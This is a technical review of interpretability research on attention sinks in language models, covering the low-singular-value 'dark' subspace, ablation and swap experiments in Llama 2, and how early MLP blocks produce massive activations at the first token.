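Training choices can affect this shape. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the residual stream during training. The version trained with dropout had generally lower singular values, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. They attribute this to dropout encouraging redundant storage of information, which leaves some directions contributing little extra information.

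In the ten models Xu studied, from the Pythia, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, the singular values have no clear gap at the 5% cutoff. The largest one inside the dark subspace is within 0.3% of the smallest one outside it. The mean square of the singular values inside the subspace is 0.31 to 0.41 times the average over all directions, so a typical step in the subspace moves the logits roughly 60% as far as a typical step in the full space. In the toy model, by contrast, the dark direction has a thirtieth of the effect of the other. In most of the ten models, the dark directions affect the logits only somewhat less than average, except possibly the few with the lowest singular values.

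A smooth spectrum also makes the individual directions near the cutoff partly accidental, because a tiny change to the weights can rotate two directions into each other when their singular values are almost equal. We can therefore conclude little from any one of these directions or from which side of the cutoff it falls on.

Others have tried different cutoffs. Stolfo and colleagues used the bottom 40 directions for Llama 2 7B, about 1% of the total. Kuleshova and colleagues built a detector for answers that the source text doesn't support, and varied the number of dark directions it used. Eight were sometimes too few, and 256 may have been too many for Google's gemma-3-4b, where they make up 10% of all directions. Results were mostly stable in between, and Kuleshova and colleagues recommend 1.5% to 3% for anyone who doesn't want to tune the number. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, swapping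 the dark parts of ordinary tokens between texts damaged the model's ability to copy a repeated sequence, and the damage increased steadily as the subspace grew from 64 to 205 directions.

None of these results shows which cutoff is best for sinks. For a single vector, such as the one at the BOS token, it is better to report how much of it lies in the bottom 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% than to pick one cutoff. If 99% of its length is in the bottom 1%, it lies almost entirely in the model's darkest directions. If it reaches 99% only at the bottom 5%, the claim that it is dark is weaker, because in a smooth spectrum many of those directions are nearly as bright as the ones just outside. Cancedda also suggests dividing the dark subspace into finer bands.

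### Two ways to state how dark a vector is

Cancedda measures the dark part of a vector with the U-dark ratio, which divides it by the rest:

r = ‖P h‖ / ‖h − P h‖

Kuleshova and colleagues divide by the whole vector instead. This gives the dark norm share, which they call the Dark Matter Ratio and use as a score of how much a model relies on its context:

s = ‖P h‖ / ‖h‖

The two parts are at right angles, so the squared length of h is the sum of their squared lengths. Each measure therefore determines the other:

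s = r / √(1 + r²) and r = s / √(1 − s²)

On average, a random vector has 5% of its squared length in a subspace with 5% of the directions. Its dark norm share is about √0.05 = 0.22, and its U-dark ratio is about √(0.05/0.95) = 0.23. With 4,096 coordinates, about 95% of random vectors have a dark norm share between 0.20 and 0.24.

| | U-dark ratio r | Dark norm share s | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
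| Random vector | 0.23 | 0.22 | 5% |
| | 0.75 | 0.60 | 36% |
| Equal parts | 1 | 0.71 | 50% |
| | 3 | 0.95 | 90% |
| Almost entirely dark | 10 | 0.995 | 99% |

The baseline, which is the share a random vector would have, depends on the cutoff. If the subspace contains a fraction f of the directions, the baseline is about √f, which is 0.10 for the bottom 1% and 0.32 for the bottom 10%. A share of 0.3 is therefore three times the baseline for the bottom 1% but slightly below it for the bottom 10%.

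These numbers are easy to misread because a ratio of 0.75 means a share of 0.6 and only 36% of the squared length. Some results use squared lengths instead. Xu reports that *HARP*'s subspace contains 69% of the squared norm of the final state in the base version of Qwen3-8B, which corresponds to a dark norm share of 0.83.

A few extremely dark tokens can also pull up the mean ratio of a whole group, because the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose two tokens have ratios of 0.5 and 9.5. Their mean ratio is 5, which would describe a token that is almost entirely dark. Their dark norm shares are 0.45 and 0.99, with a mean of 0.72, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1. The share is therefore the safer measure for groups, preferably with a median or a histogram.

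A sink's share should also be compared with the shares of other tokens at the same layer of the same model, because a random vector is too low a baseline. In trained models, far more than 5% of the residual stream lies in these directions, even at ordinary tokens. On 100 passages from Wikipedia, Kuleshova and colleagues found that the dark part had 58% of the norm in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 77% in that of Qwen3-8B, though it made up only 25% and 11% of the norm of the logits. A share of 0.6 at a sink in one of these models would seem remarkable compared with 0.22 for a random vector, but it might be no higher than the share at neighbouring tokens.

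For sinks with massive activations, the large coordinates are worth checking separately. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found massive activations in only two coordinates. If those two make up nearly all of a vector's length, its dark norm share depends mostly on how dark those two axes are and hardly on the other 4,094 coordinates. Applying P to a vector with the two large values and zeros elsewhere measures this directly. Removing the two coordinates and measuring what is left would show whether the rest of the vector is also dark.

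### The first token in Llama 2, layer by layer

Cancedda plotted the length of the BOS token's residual stream at each layer of Llama 2 13B, along with the lengths of its components inside and outside the dark subspace. The plot shows no sign of a sink in layers 0 to 2. At layer 3, the MLP block adds a very long vector that lies almost entirely in the dark subspace, and the token's residual stream stays largely in that subspace through most of the network.

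In the last few layers, attention and MLP blocks erase the long vector and then write a different one, which encodes the model's prediction for the first word of a text. This change makes sense because the model has to make that prediction at the BOS position, and a state hidden from the unembedding would be of little use for it. An average over all layers, or a measurement at the last layer only, would therefore understate how much of the token lies in the low-singular-value subspace in the middle layers.

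The other two models follow the same outline but differ in the details:

| Model | Layers that write the vector | Dark for the unembedding | Dark for the input embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | yes | yes |
| Llama 2 13B | 3 | yes | yes |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 and 8 | yes | no |

The last column shows the result of repeating the construction with the input embedding matrix, which turns tokens into initial vectors. In the two smaller models, the sink vector lies mostly outside the main directions of both matrices, but in the largest it lies mostly outside only those of the unembedding. So whatever leads training to put the vector there doesn't require it to lie outside the input embedding's main directions too, at least in the 70B model.

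The BOS token can attend only to itself, so its residual stream is identical in every text, and each model has exactly one BOS vector per layer. These profiles therefore have no sampling error, and more prompts would add no information. But the first-token evidence comes from only three related models, trained by the same company with the same tokenizer.

### Other tokens that attract attention

Other tokens differ from text to text, so they provide a larger sample. In the 405 web prompts, Cancedda compared all tokens with those that received steady attention from later tokens, chosen at each layer by the high-mean, low-variance rule.

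In Llama 2 13B, the mean U-dark ratios for the selected tokens and for all tokens start to separate around layer 13. The mean for the selected tokens grows considerably from there, while the mean for all tokens stays below 0.75 (a dark norm share of 0.6) at every layer. In the 7B and 70B models, the curves have different shapes, but the difference between the groups is even larger.

Cancedda also tested whether the selected tokens look like BOS to the attention heads. A token whose key resembles that of BOS should attract many of the same queries. The measure is

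key similarity at a layer = average over heads and tokens of (h_t W_k) · (h_0 W_k)

where h_t is the residual stream at token t, h_0 is that of BOS, and W_k is the matrix that produces a head's keys. For all tokens in the 13B model, this value falls steadily with depth. For the selected tokens it levels off, so the gap between the groups widens at about the same depth as the gap in the U-dark ratio. Cancedda concludes that the selected tokens act as additional sinks.

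An earlier version of Cancedda's paper, from February 2024, was more cautious about the same tokens. The cosine similarity between their whole residual streams and that of BOS was close to zero, about the same as for all tokens. The tokens were darker than average but pointed in a different direction from BOS, as if they occupied another part of the dark subspace. Cancedda left open whether they were sinks.

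Both results can be true. In this model, a head's key matrix projects the residual stream from 5,120 dimensions to 128, so two vectors can point in quite different directions and still produce similar keys. Key similarity is also the more relevant measure, because attention depends on keys and not on the residual stream as a whole. However, the formula as written uses an unnormalized dot product, which grows with the length of the vectors, so a token with a longer residual stream vector could score higher without resembling BOS any more closely. Computing the cosine similarity of the keys would settle this, but neither version reports it.

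The near-zero cosine is still odd because Wong and colleagues found additional sinks in several models that point in nearly the same direction as BOS. The selected group may be a mixture of strong sinks and ordinary tokens, which could explain the low cosine. Suppose 5% of its tokens are strong sinks with a U-dark ratio of 20 and a cosine of 1 with BOS, and the other 95% are ordinary tokens with a ratio of 0.7 and a cosine of 0. The group's mean ratio would be 1.67, far above that of ordinary tokens, but its mean cosine would be only 0.05. The averages would then be a poor guide to most of the selected tokens.

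The timing is evidence against this, because strong additional sinks in Llama 2 seem to form at the same layer as the BOS sink. The gap should therefore open at around layer 4, not layer 13. However, Cancedda noted that the selection rule seemed less accurate before layer 15, and wrongly selected tokens could hide an early gap. A histogram of the U-dark ratio at a few layers would show whether most selected tokens are moderately dark or a few are extremely dark.

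Even if most additional sinks are dark, that wouldn't show that being dark attracts attention. Periods and newlines are common among these sinks, and they may have large dark components for an unrelated reason, such as carrying little information about which specific word comes next. A fairer test would compare periods that attract attention with periods that don't, at the same layer and at similar positions in the text. If the first group is darker, the type of token can't explain the difference.

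The heads might instead respond to another part of the vector. A token's key depends on its whole residual stream, and the part outside the dark subspace is never exactly zero. A small component there could produce most of the score if the key matrices amplify it enough. The U-dark ratio can't detect this because it measures how much of the vector lies in the dark subspace, not which parts the heads use. Testing this requires removing the dark part and checking whether the attention goes elsewhere.

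## Testing whether the sink depends on the subspace

In Llama 2, the BOS vector lies almost entirely in the dark subspace through most layers, but that doesn't mean the model depends on anything there. Cancedda first considered the possibility that some components are useless and that training has directed their output to where it barely affects the logits. If so, deleting everything in the dark subspace would hardly change the loss.

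To test this, Cancedda ran the Llama 2 models on the same 405 English web prompts with parts of the internal vectors deleted, and measured the loss.

### The filters and the random control

The spectral filters use the 20 bands of singular directions, where band 1 has the largest singular values and band 20 is the dark subspace. Let Pⱼ be the projection onto band j of the unembedding. The simplest filter, Φ, keeps the top k bands:

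Φₖ h = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ) h

Φ₂₀ changes nothing, and Φ₁₉ removes only the dark subspace. Cancedda built a second set of Φ filters from the bands of the input embedding matrix.

The Ψ filter removes only what is dark to both matrices:

Ψₖ h = h − Dᵤ Dₑ h

Here Dₑ and Dᵤ project onto bands k + 1 to 20 of the input embedding and the unembedding, respectively. The filter projects h onto the embedding's lower bands, projects that onto the unembedding's lower bands, and subtracts the result from h. This usually removes much less than Φ does. If the two dark subspaces were unrelated, Φ₁₉ would remove about 22% of a random vector's length, and Ψ₁₉ about 5%, measured by the length of the part subtracted.

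The Ω filter keeps the top k bands and the last one:

Ωₖ h = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ + P₂₀) h

In the 13B model, with 256 directions per band, the three filters do the following:

| Filter | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Φ₁₉ | Bands 1 to 19 | The dark subspace, 256 directions |
| Ψ₁₉ | Everything else | Only what is dark to both matrices |
| Ω₁₄ | Bands 1 to 14 and band 20 | Bands 15 to 19, 1,280 directions |

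Deleting any 256 directions is likely to do some harm, so a rise in loss doesn't by itself show that the dark directions are special. As a control, Cancedda removed the same number of random perpendicular directions. If removing the dark directions raises the loss more, the number of directions can't explain the difference.

The effect could still come from how much of the vector is removed. If a BOS vector has a U-dark ratio of 10, deleting the dark subspace removes 99% of its squared length, while deleting 256 random directions removes about 5%. Xu ran into a milder form of this problem at the final state, where in eight of ten models, replacing the dark part changed the squared length 2.8 to 5.6 times as much as replacing a random part did. Xu therefore rescaled the random changes to the same length as the dark ones. Cancedda's control doesn't do this, so it can't show whether the dark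 directions are especially sensitive or just hold more of the vector.

### Filtering one MLP block at a time

Cancedda first filtered the output of a single MLP block before it entered the residual stream, and repeated this for every layer. In the 13B model, filtering layer 0 or layer 3 did far more harm than filtering any other layer.

At layer 3, the loss stayed high until the Φ filter let the last band through, whether the bands came from the unembedding or from the input embedding. The Ψ filter also did more harm than random removal at every setting. So the model depends on something this block writes in the low-singular-value directions of both matrices. The same block writes the long vector at the BOS token.

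The output matrix of layer 0's MLP block also has large weights into the dark subspace, but the model doesn't seem to depend especially on what the block writes there. Under the unembedding filters, the loss starts to recover steadily once about 40% of the directions are back, and Ψ does roughly as much harm as random removal. Under the input-embedding filters, the loss stays at around 9 until about 90% of the directions are back. A loss of 9 is close to the 10.4 that uniform guessing over the vocabulary would give, so the model has stopped working.

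Cancedda concludes that the layer-0 block writes mostly in directions that are dark to the input embedding but visible to the unembedding. The block may be converting tokens from the model's input format to its output format. Large weights into the dark subspace show only that a block can write there, so one has to filter the block's output to find out whether the model uses what it writes.

The MLP blocks that write the BOS vector in the 7B and 70B models also operate in the dark subspace. In the 70B model, this vector isn't dark to the input embedding, so Ψ should leave most of it in place and Φ is the better filter.

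### Filtering the whole residual stream

The next test applied the filters to the residual stream of every token, after one layer at a time. Blocks only add to the stream, so a vector that the filter deletes after layer 10 stays missing unless a later block writes it again.

In the 13B model, even a mild filter after layer 3 raised the loss considerably, and the loss dropped sharply when the last band came back. Ψ did more harm than random removal up to somewhere between layers 20 and 25. It makes sense for the gap to close with depth, because a filter applied late leaves fewer attention blocks that need a sink. (Removing the last band after the final layer also raises the loss more than random removal does, but no attention follows that point, so the sink can't be the cause there.)

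The model therefore uses the dark signals. But this filter changes every token in the prompt, so the damage could come from changing the BOS token, the other tokens, or both.

### Separating the BOS token from the others

To separate them, Cancedda used the fact that the BOS vector is the same in every text. The swap test takes vectors at the same layer and position in two different prompts and splits each into the part the filter would keep and the part the filter would delete. It then adds the second part to the vector from the other prompt instead of discarding it. For example, the 12th token of a text about bears might get the dark part of the 12th token of a recipe.

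This test replaced each token's dark part with one from an unrelated text, which changed the dark parts of all tokens except BOS, whose replacement was identical to the original. Restoring the last band then no longer reduced the loss sharply. Evidently, ordinary tokens don't need their own dark parts to keep the average loss about the same.

Cancedda then did roughly the opposite and applied the Φ filter to the BOS token alone. The sharp drop was back.

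| Test | Dark part of BOS | Dark part of other tokens | Sharp drop in loss when the last band returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter all tokens | Deleted | Deleted | Yes |
| Swap between prompts | Intact | From another text | No |
| Filter BOS only | Deleted | Intact | Yes |

The damage depends on the BOS token. Since only attention moves information between positions, a change to the BOS vector can harm predictions elsewhere only through the heads that attend to it. The BOS vector holds no information about the text, so those heads can't lose any content, but they can lose a place to put unneeded attention. Together, the swap and the BOS-only filter are good evidence that the dark part of the BOS vector matters because it makes the token a sink.

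This case is not conclusive, because the swap gives ordinary tokens a realistic dark part, while the BOS-only filter removes the BOS token's dark part entirely. Deletion may simply be more disruptive than replacement. Deleting the dark part of every token except BOS would be a closer comparison, but Cancedda doesn't report doing this.

The swap also happens after a single layer. Earlier blocks have already used the text's own dark signals, and later blocks may restore some of them, so the test probably understates how much the dark parts of ordinary tokens matter.

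It also provides little evidence about additional sinks. If a period acts as a sink because of its dark part, the swap moves that part to the token at the same position in the other prompt, and that token may become a sink instead. Both prompts could then have about as many sinks as before, but at different positions.

### From loss to attention

Cancedda inferred from the loss that the sink had failed, but the loss would rise under either of two kinds of failure. Heads may stop attending to the BOS token and spread their attention over other tokens. Or they may keep attending to it, but its value vectors are no longer small, so attention placed there disturbs the output.

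Measuring the attention would show which of these happens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) measured it in Llama 3 8B after removing only the first layer's MLP output from the BOS token. Normally, 85% to 100% of the heads in a layer have a sink at BOS, by a measure with a threshold of 0.3. After the removal, no head in any layer had one. The BOS vector is normally at least a hundred times as long as the vectors of other tokens, but after the removal it stayed within twice their length.

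In that model, the heads stop attending to BOS when Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues remove everything the block wrote, whether dark or not. Their experiment shows that the sink depends on the vector, but it doesn't test whether the vector has to be dark.

Cancedda's tests don't quite establish this either. Each layer has only one BOS vector, which takes up a single direction. A filter that removes 256 directions destroys the vector because it lies in their span, but removing only the vector's own direction would presumably do the same damage. The other 255 directions may have nothing to do with the sink. The tests support the claims that the sink depends on a particular vector and that this vector lies in the dark subspace, but they don't show that a vector outside the subspace couldn't produce the sink.

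One could test whether the sink depends on the exact direction by replacing the BOS vector's component in the low-singular-value subspace with a random vector of the same length from that subspace. If the sink survives, any component of that length in the subspace is probably enough to produce it. The sink seems much more likely to disappear, since heads need a key that matches their queries, and that would mean the exact direction matters.

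### Deleting other bands instead

If the last band matters mainly because of the sink, a model should tolerate losing other bands as long as it keeps the last one. The Ω filters test this prediction.

When applied after layer 12 of the 13B model, Ω₁₄ removes 25% of the directions, five times as many as the dark subspace contains. The loss rises only from 2.47 to 2.74 (perplexity from 11.8 to 15.5), so the model gets worse but still works.

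The best comparison for Ω₁₄ is Φ₁₅, which also keeps 15 bands and differs only in keeping band 15 instead of band 20. Under the Φ filters, loss drops sharply only once band 20 is kept. Two filters of the same size can therefore have very different effects, depending on whether they leave the BOS vector intact.

Cancedda repeated the layer-12 measurements on five samples of similar size from the same source to estimate the error. Further checks with the 7B and 70B models and with 117 prompts of code (14,641 tokens) supported the same conclusion. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of the 405 prompts.

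Cancedda suggests that models could be compressed by dropping directions that have small singular values but play no part in the sink. That seems optimistic on this evidence. The filter acts after only one layer, and the 31% increase in perplexity is already a large increase. Compression would remove the directions from all layers at once, and the damage might add up.

### Text generated under each filter

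Loss measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote. Cancedda also had the filtered 13B model write continuations, with each filter applied after a single layer. One prompt advertises flights to see grizzly bears in Alaska. With 10% of the directions removed, the results were as follows:

| Filter applied after | Ψ | Random directions | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Fluent | Fluent | Fluent |
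| Layer 3 | Loops of letters and numbers | Repeats a question about beauty | Fluent, on the size of bears |
| Layer 4 | Strings of initials | Repeats advice about wild animals | Fluent |
| Layer 10 | Repeats an odd phrase about salmon | Fluent | Fluent |
| Layer 22 | Readable, with muddled dates | Fluent | Fluent |
| Layer 32 | Fluent | Fluent | Fluent |

The generated text follows the same pattern as the losses. Ψ has no obvious effect on the text when applied after layer 0, before the BOS vector exists, but ruins the text when applied right after layer 3, which writes that vector. The harm decreases at later layers. Ω leaves the text fluent at every layer tested, even though it deletes more than Ψ does.

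When the filters removed 20% of the directions, random removal also produced nonsense after layers 3, 5 and 7 on a prompt about the tuatara, a New Zealand reptile, while Ω still left the text coherent. The February 2024 version of Cancedda's paper includes samples with only 5% removed. On the same prompt, applying Ψ after layer 3 produced strings of repeated digits, and random removal had no visible effect.

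Cancedda noticed that Ψ often makes the model repeat itself. Many attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and Cancedda suggests that without a sink, heads that should be inactive may copy too, causing the repetition.

This is plausible, but the samples are weak evidence for it. Each is a single random draw, and other filters also cause repetition. In one of the samples with 5% removed, the model under Ω repeats a sentence about researchers at the University of Leicester, although its sink should be intact. The gibberish after layers 3 and 4 is stronger evidence than the repetition.

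### Side effects of deletion

RMSNorm rescales a vector according to its total length, so deleting one part of the vector enlarges the rest. Suppose the BOS vector has 10 units in the dark subspace and 1 unit outside it. Its length is √101, or about 10. If a filter deletes the dark part, the length falls to 1, and after RMSNorm the next block receives the outside part at about 10 times its usual size. Some of the damage could come from this amplification rather than from the missing sink vector.

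Deletion also sets the dark part to zero, and there is no reason to think that zero is a neutral value for a model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point and lists alternatives: replacing an activation with its average over many texts, with its value on another text, or with the constant that gives the lowest loss. None of these helps with the BOS token. Its vector is the same in every text, so the first two replacements leave it unchanged, and the best constant can't give a higher loss than the original vector.

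*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) separates two sources of damage from replacing part of a model's state. The model loses information about the input, and it receives a misleading value, which the paper calls spoofing. The dark part of the BOS vector contains no information about the text, so all of the damage from deleting it must come from spoofing. The model does depend on this vector, but in the way it depends on a fixed weight rather than on a signal that carries information about the text.

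Massive activations behave similarly. *Mind the Spike* (2026) cites Sun and colleagues' finding that setting these activations to zero badly damages language models, while fixing them at their average makes almost no difference. The model's performance depends on the large values being present, but hardly on how they vary.

More broadly, an altered state may be unlike any the model normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that several common ways of editing internal states have this effect. It can be harmless, for example when the change lies in directions that later layers ignore, but it can also activate pathways that are never active on ordinary inputs, and the result is then little evidence of how the model normally works. Any change to the BOS token's state has this effect, because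 the model normally produces only one BOS state at each layer.

It's hard to tell from the edited state which case applies. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways, inactive on all the test prompts, to four language models. They then looked for edits that produced the expected answer only because of these pathways. Two common measures of how far an edited state is from natural ones were little help in telling the cases apart, with average scores between 0.21 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

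In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. For one method and task in Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30%. The problem may therefore be rare in some models and common in others. They did not test Llama 2.

They detect such cases by holding later neurons within their normal ranges and checking how much of the effect disappears. One could adapt this test to the BOS-only filter. If the loss stays high when the neurons are held in range, the missing sink is the more likely cause. If the loss recovers, abnormal activity probably caused much of the damage.

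### What an average loss can hide

Cancedda concludes from the swap test that the primary function of the dark subspace is to enable the attention sink. An average loss can't support a conclusion that strong, because a signal that matters a great deal for a few tokens will barely change the average over thousands. For example, the swaps that Kuleshova and colleagues used to damage copying in Qwen3-8B mostly left the loss on ordinary text close to normal.

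The prompts are also short, averaging 33 tokens. Cancedda originally expected dark signals to carry information over long distances in a text without interfering with next-word prediction. In such short prompts, these signals would have little opportunity to affect the loss. The swap test is much stronger evidence that the BOS token matters than that the dark parts of other tokens don't matter.

All of these filtering results come from the Llama 2 family, though the agreement between its three model sizes is reassuring.

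### Repeating the tests

Most of these gaps are cheap to close in a model with open weights:

1. Find the layers that write the BOS vector, and measure the loss with Φ₁₉ and without any filter after each layer. If several layers write the vector, filter their MLP outputs together as well as separately.
2. Use two random controls, one that removes the same number of directions and one that changes the vector by the same length.
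3. Delete the dark part of the BOS token alone, then of every token except BOS. Run the swap as a third test.
4. Record the attention that BOS receives before and after each change, with the same threshold for a sink. A rise in loss doesn't show that the sink has gone.
5. Replace the dark part of the BOS vector with random vectors of the same length, both inside and outside the dark subspace. This keeps RMSNorm from amplifying the remainder.
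6. Leave the prediction made at the BOS position itself out of the loss. With 33-token prompts it is about 3% of all predictions, and the filter damages it directly.
7. Include texts of at least several hundred tokens and a task that depends on the context, such as copying.
8. For such a task, add a control that does equal damage to ordinary text. Kuleshova and colleagues looked for a set of directions in the middle of the spectrum whose swap raised the loss on Wikipedia text by the same amount, to within 0.01. In Qwen3-8B, this took between 205 and 3,690 directions, depending on the layers.

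## Tracing how the sink vector is written and how attention heads use it

The filtering experiments show that Llama 2 depends on a long vector at the BOS token, but not how the model produces this vector or why attention heads respond to it. Several papers from 2026 explain most of these steps. They start from massive activations rather than the unembedding, but in Llama 2 they describe the same vector.

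### From the early MLP to the late blocks

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tracked the three largest coordinates of the residual stream through seven Llama and Qwen models. (This is a different group from Sun, Chen and colleagues, who described massive activations in 2024.) At the first token, these coordinates start at ordinary values, jump at one or two early blocks, stay nearly constant through the middle of the network and drop back near the end. The paper calls these coordinates spike channels and the tokens where they jump spike tokens.

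Blocks in the middle of the network change the spike channels by only 0.1% to 1% of their existing values. Because blocks only add to the residual stream, the large values stay until a late block adds roughly their negative.

The early blocks where the massive activations appear match the MLPs that Cancedda found writing the sink vector, which are in layer 1 of Llama 2 7B and layer 3 of the 13B model, counting layers from 0. Sun, Canziani and colleagues count attention and MLP blocks separately and start from 1, so the MLP in layer L is their block 2(L + 1), and these two MLPs are blocks 4 and 8. Cancedda describes the vector by its singular directions, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe it by its largest coordinates.

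The late blocks also match. In the 7B model, block 62, the MLP in the second-to-last layer (layer 30), cancels the large values. In the 13B model, the MLP in layer 38 and the attention block in layer 39 cancel them together, which fits Cancedda's observation that both attention and MLP blocks help erase the vector. Attention can therefore use the full vector in 29 of the 7B model's 32 layers and 35 of the 13B model's 40.

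RMSNorm removes the vector's length before the late MLP receives it, so the MLP's output cannot depend directly on that length. The size of the correction must come from the MLP's weights, and the cancellation works only if the vector always arrives with about the same length. This holds at the BOS token, where the vector is identical in every text.

Other models use more than one block to write or remove the large values. Qwen2.5 7B has two early blocks that write them, and Qwen2.5 14B has four late blocks that remove them. To find the early block in a new model, one can record each MLP's output at the first token. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, select an MLP if the largest coordinate of its average output is above 100 and more than ten times the median.

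### How an MLP turns a moderate input into a huge output

If the learned weights γ are folded into the next matrices, RMSNorm gives every input to the MLP the same length, √d, where d is the number of coordinates. The first token's input therefore differs from the others only in direction.

Call the normalized input x. Hidden unit i of the MLP computes two dot products with x, one with a gate vector gᵢ and one with a second vector uᵢ. It passes the first through a function called SiLU and multiplies the two results. The output matrix D then combines the hidden units, so output coordinate k is

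yₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ · SiLU(gᵢ · x) · (uᵢ · x)

SiLU(z) equals z / (1 + exp(−z)), which is close to z when z is large and positive and close to 0 when z is large and negative. At spike tokens in Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU changes the gate values so little that one can leave it out:

yₖ ≈ Σᵢ Dₖᵢ (gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x) = xᵀUₖx, where Uₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ gᵢuᵢᵀ

Each output coordinate is now a quadratic form in x, with its own matrix Uₖ. Only the symmetric part of that matrix, Sₖ = (Uₖ + Uₖᵀ)/2, affects the result. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors s₁, s₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which gives

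yₖ ≈ λ₁(s₁ · x)² + λ₂(s₂ · x)² + …

For most coordinates, no eigenvalue stands out. For the spike channels, one eigenvalue λ is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so a single term is enough:

yₖ ≈ λ(s · x)² = λ · d · cos²θ

Here s is the eigenvector that belongs to λ, and θ is the angle between s and the input. (The paper prints the last expression with √d and cos θ, which leaves out a square.)

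In Llama 2 7B, d is 4,096. A random input has an average cos²θ of 1/4,096, so the output is about λ. An input with a cosine of 0.5 gives 1,024λ, so a moderate change in direction can make the output a thousand times larger.

The large eigenvalue comes from a few hidden units that have unusually large entries in D and nearly parallel vectors gᵢ and uᵢ. When gᵢ and uᵢ are parallel, gᵢuᵢᵀ responds to just one direction. Quadratic forms this strong appear only in the blocks that write or cancel the massive activations.

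All the spike channels in a block share nearly the same s, which is why they jump together and the ratios between their values barely change. If one channel has an eigenvalue of 2 and another has −1, every input along s produces values in the ratio 2 to −1, however closely the input aligns with s.

Mao and colleagues object that leaving out SiLU is a fair approximation in only one of the six models they tested. The cosine similarity between the gate values at the first token before and after SiLU was 0.97 in Llama 2 7B and 0.86 in Llama 3.2 1B, but only 0.30 in QwQ-32B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

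This objection is weaker than it seems because the comparison covers all of an MLP's hidden units, and only a few of them feed the spike channels. SiLU could suppress thousands of the other units and leave those few almost unchanged. Mao and colleagues also derive quadratic growth in their own analysis, without assuming that SiLU has no effect.

### A single input channel

That analysis looks at what happens when one input coordinate, with value c, becomes very large. Every hidden unit with a positive gate weight on that coordinate lets it through, and units with a negative gate weight shut off. The output then approaches

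y ≈ c² · Σⱼ gⱼuⱼDⱼ

The sum runs over the units with a positive gate weight. The two weights that unit j gives to the coordinate are gⱼ and uⱼ, and Dⱼ is the unit's column in the output matrix. If one unit dominates the sum and its column has a few very large entries, the output has massive activations in the corresponding dimensions.

Mao and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3.2 1B by feeding it sequences of five random tokens without a BOS token. In one example, the input to the layer 1 MLP at the first token was 8.8 on channel 894 and less than 2 in absolute value on every other channel. At the other four tokens, channel 894 was between −0.8 and 1.1. A single hidden unit accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared coefficients for this channel.

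They also gave the MLP random vectors with a few large values. Moving the largest value to channel 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to channel 0 or 1742 didn't. They report one such channel in each of their models, which also include Llama 2 7B, Ministral 3 3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In some models, the channel's value has to be strongly negative instead.

The single channel and the single direction s may be the same thing. Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold the normalization weights γ into the matrices, while Mao and colleagues leave them in the input, where a large weight can make one coordinate stand out. In Llama 2 7B, the channel is number 310, so computing s for the MLP in layer 1 and checking whether it lies mostly along that coordinate would show whether the two match.

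The claim that this channel controls the sink is less convincing. Mao and colleagues changed the channel's value at the first token in ten sentences and measured the average attention that token received in the next layer. At the normal value of 8.8, the average was 0.89. It stayed near 0.89 down to a channel value of −2.5 and fell to 0.46 only at −7.5 and below.

Setting the first token's value on channel 894 to an ordinary number such as 0 or 1 leaves the sink in place. A large value on this channel is enough to trigger the MLP in the random-vector test, but the first token doesn't seem to need one. Probably several channels push the input in the same direction, and only a strongly negative value on channel 894 outweighs the others.

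It is also hard to tell how much of a sink remains at 0.46, because heads that spread their attention evenly would give the first token a score of 0.46 in a text of five tokens and 0.29 in one of ten.

### Why the first token triggers the MLP

The BOS token is not necessary for any of this. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each token of the vocabulary at the first position and checked whether it developed massive activations:

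| Model | Share that developed massive activations | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.65% | 113 of 32,000 tokens |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.65% | 111 of 32,000 tokens |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.77% | 300 of 128,256 tokens |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.4% | 2,477 of 152,064 tokens |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.93% | 106 of 151,936 tokens |

The same tokens rarely developed them at later positions. The exceptions in the table are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data. Their embeddings are still close to their random starting values, probably because training seldom updated them.

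The explanation begins with the fact that the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is 1 in every head, whatever the queries and keys are, so the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map:

attention output = Mx, where M = Σ over heads of (output matrix × value matrix)

M is the same in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that M turns the first token toward s and that the MLP then amplifies it.

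They extend the argument to periods and newlines. The embeddings of these tokens are nearly parallel to the γ of an early RMSNorm, so they have larger norms than other tokens after normalization. In many heads, the delimiter then attends mostly to itself, whatever came before, and passes through nearly the same linear map as a first token. This helps explain why delimiters are common sinks. But because every period starts with the same embedding, it doesn't explain why Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the first period or newline in Llama 2 7B.

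The argument about first tokens also has a gap. A fixed linear map gives different outputs for different tokens, so it can't by itself explain why over 98% of the vocabulary ends up near one direction. The embeddings could share a component that M turns toward s. But if attention averages over several tokens, it preserves that component, so M should turn later tokens toward s as well.

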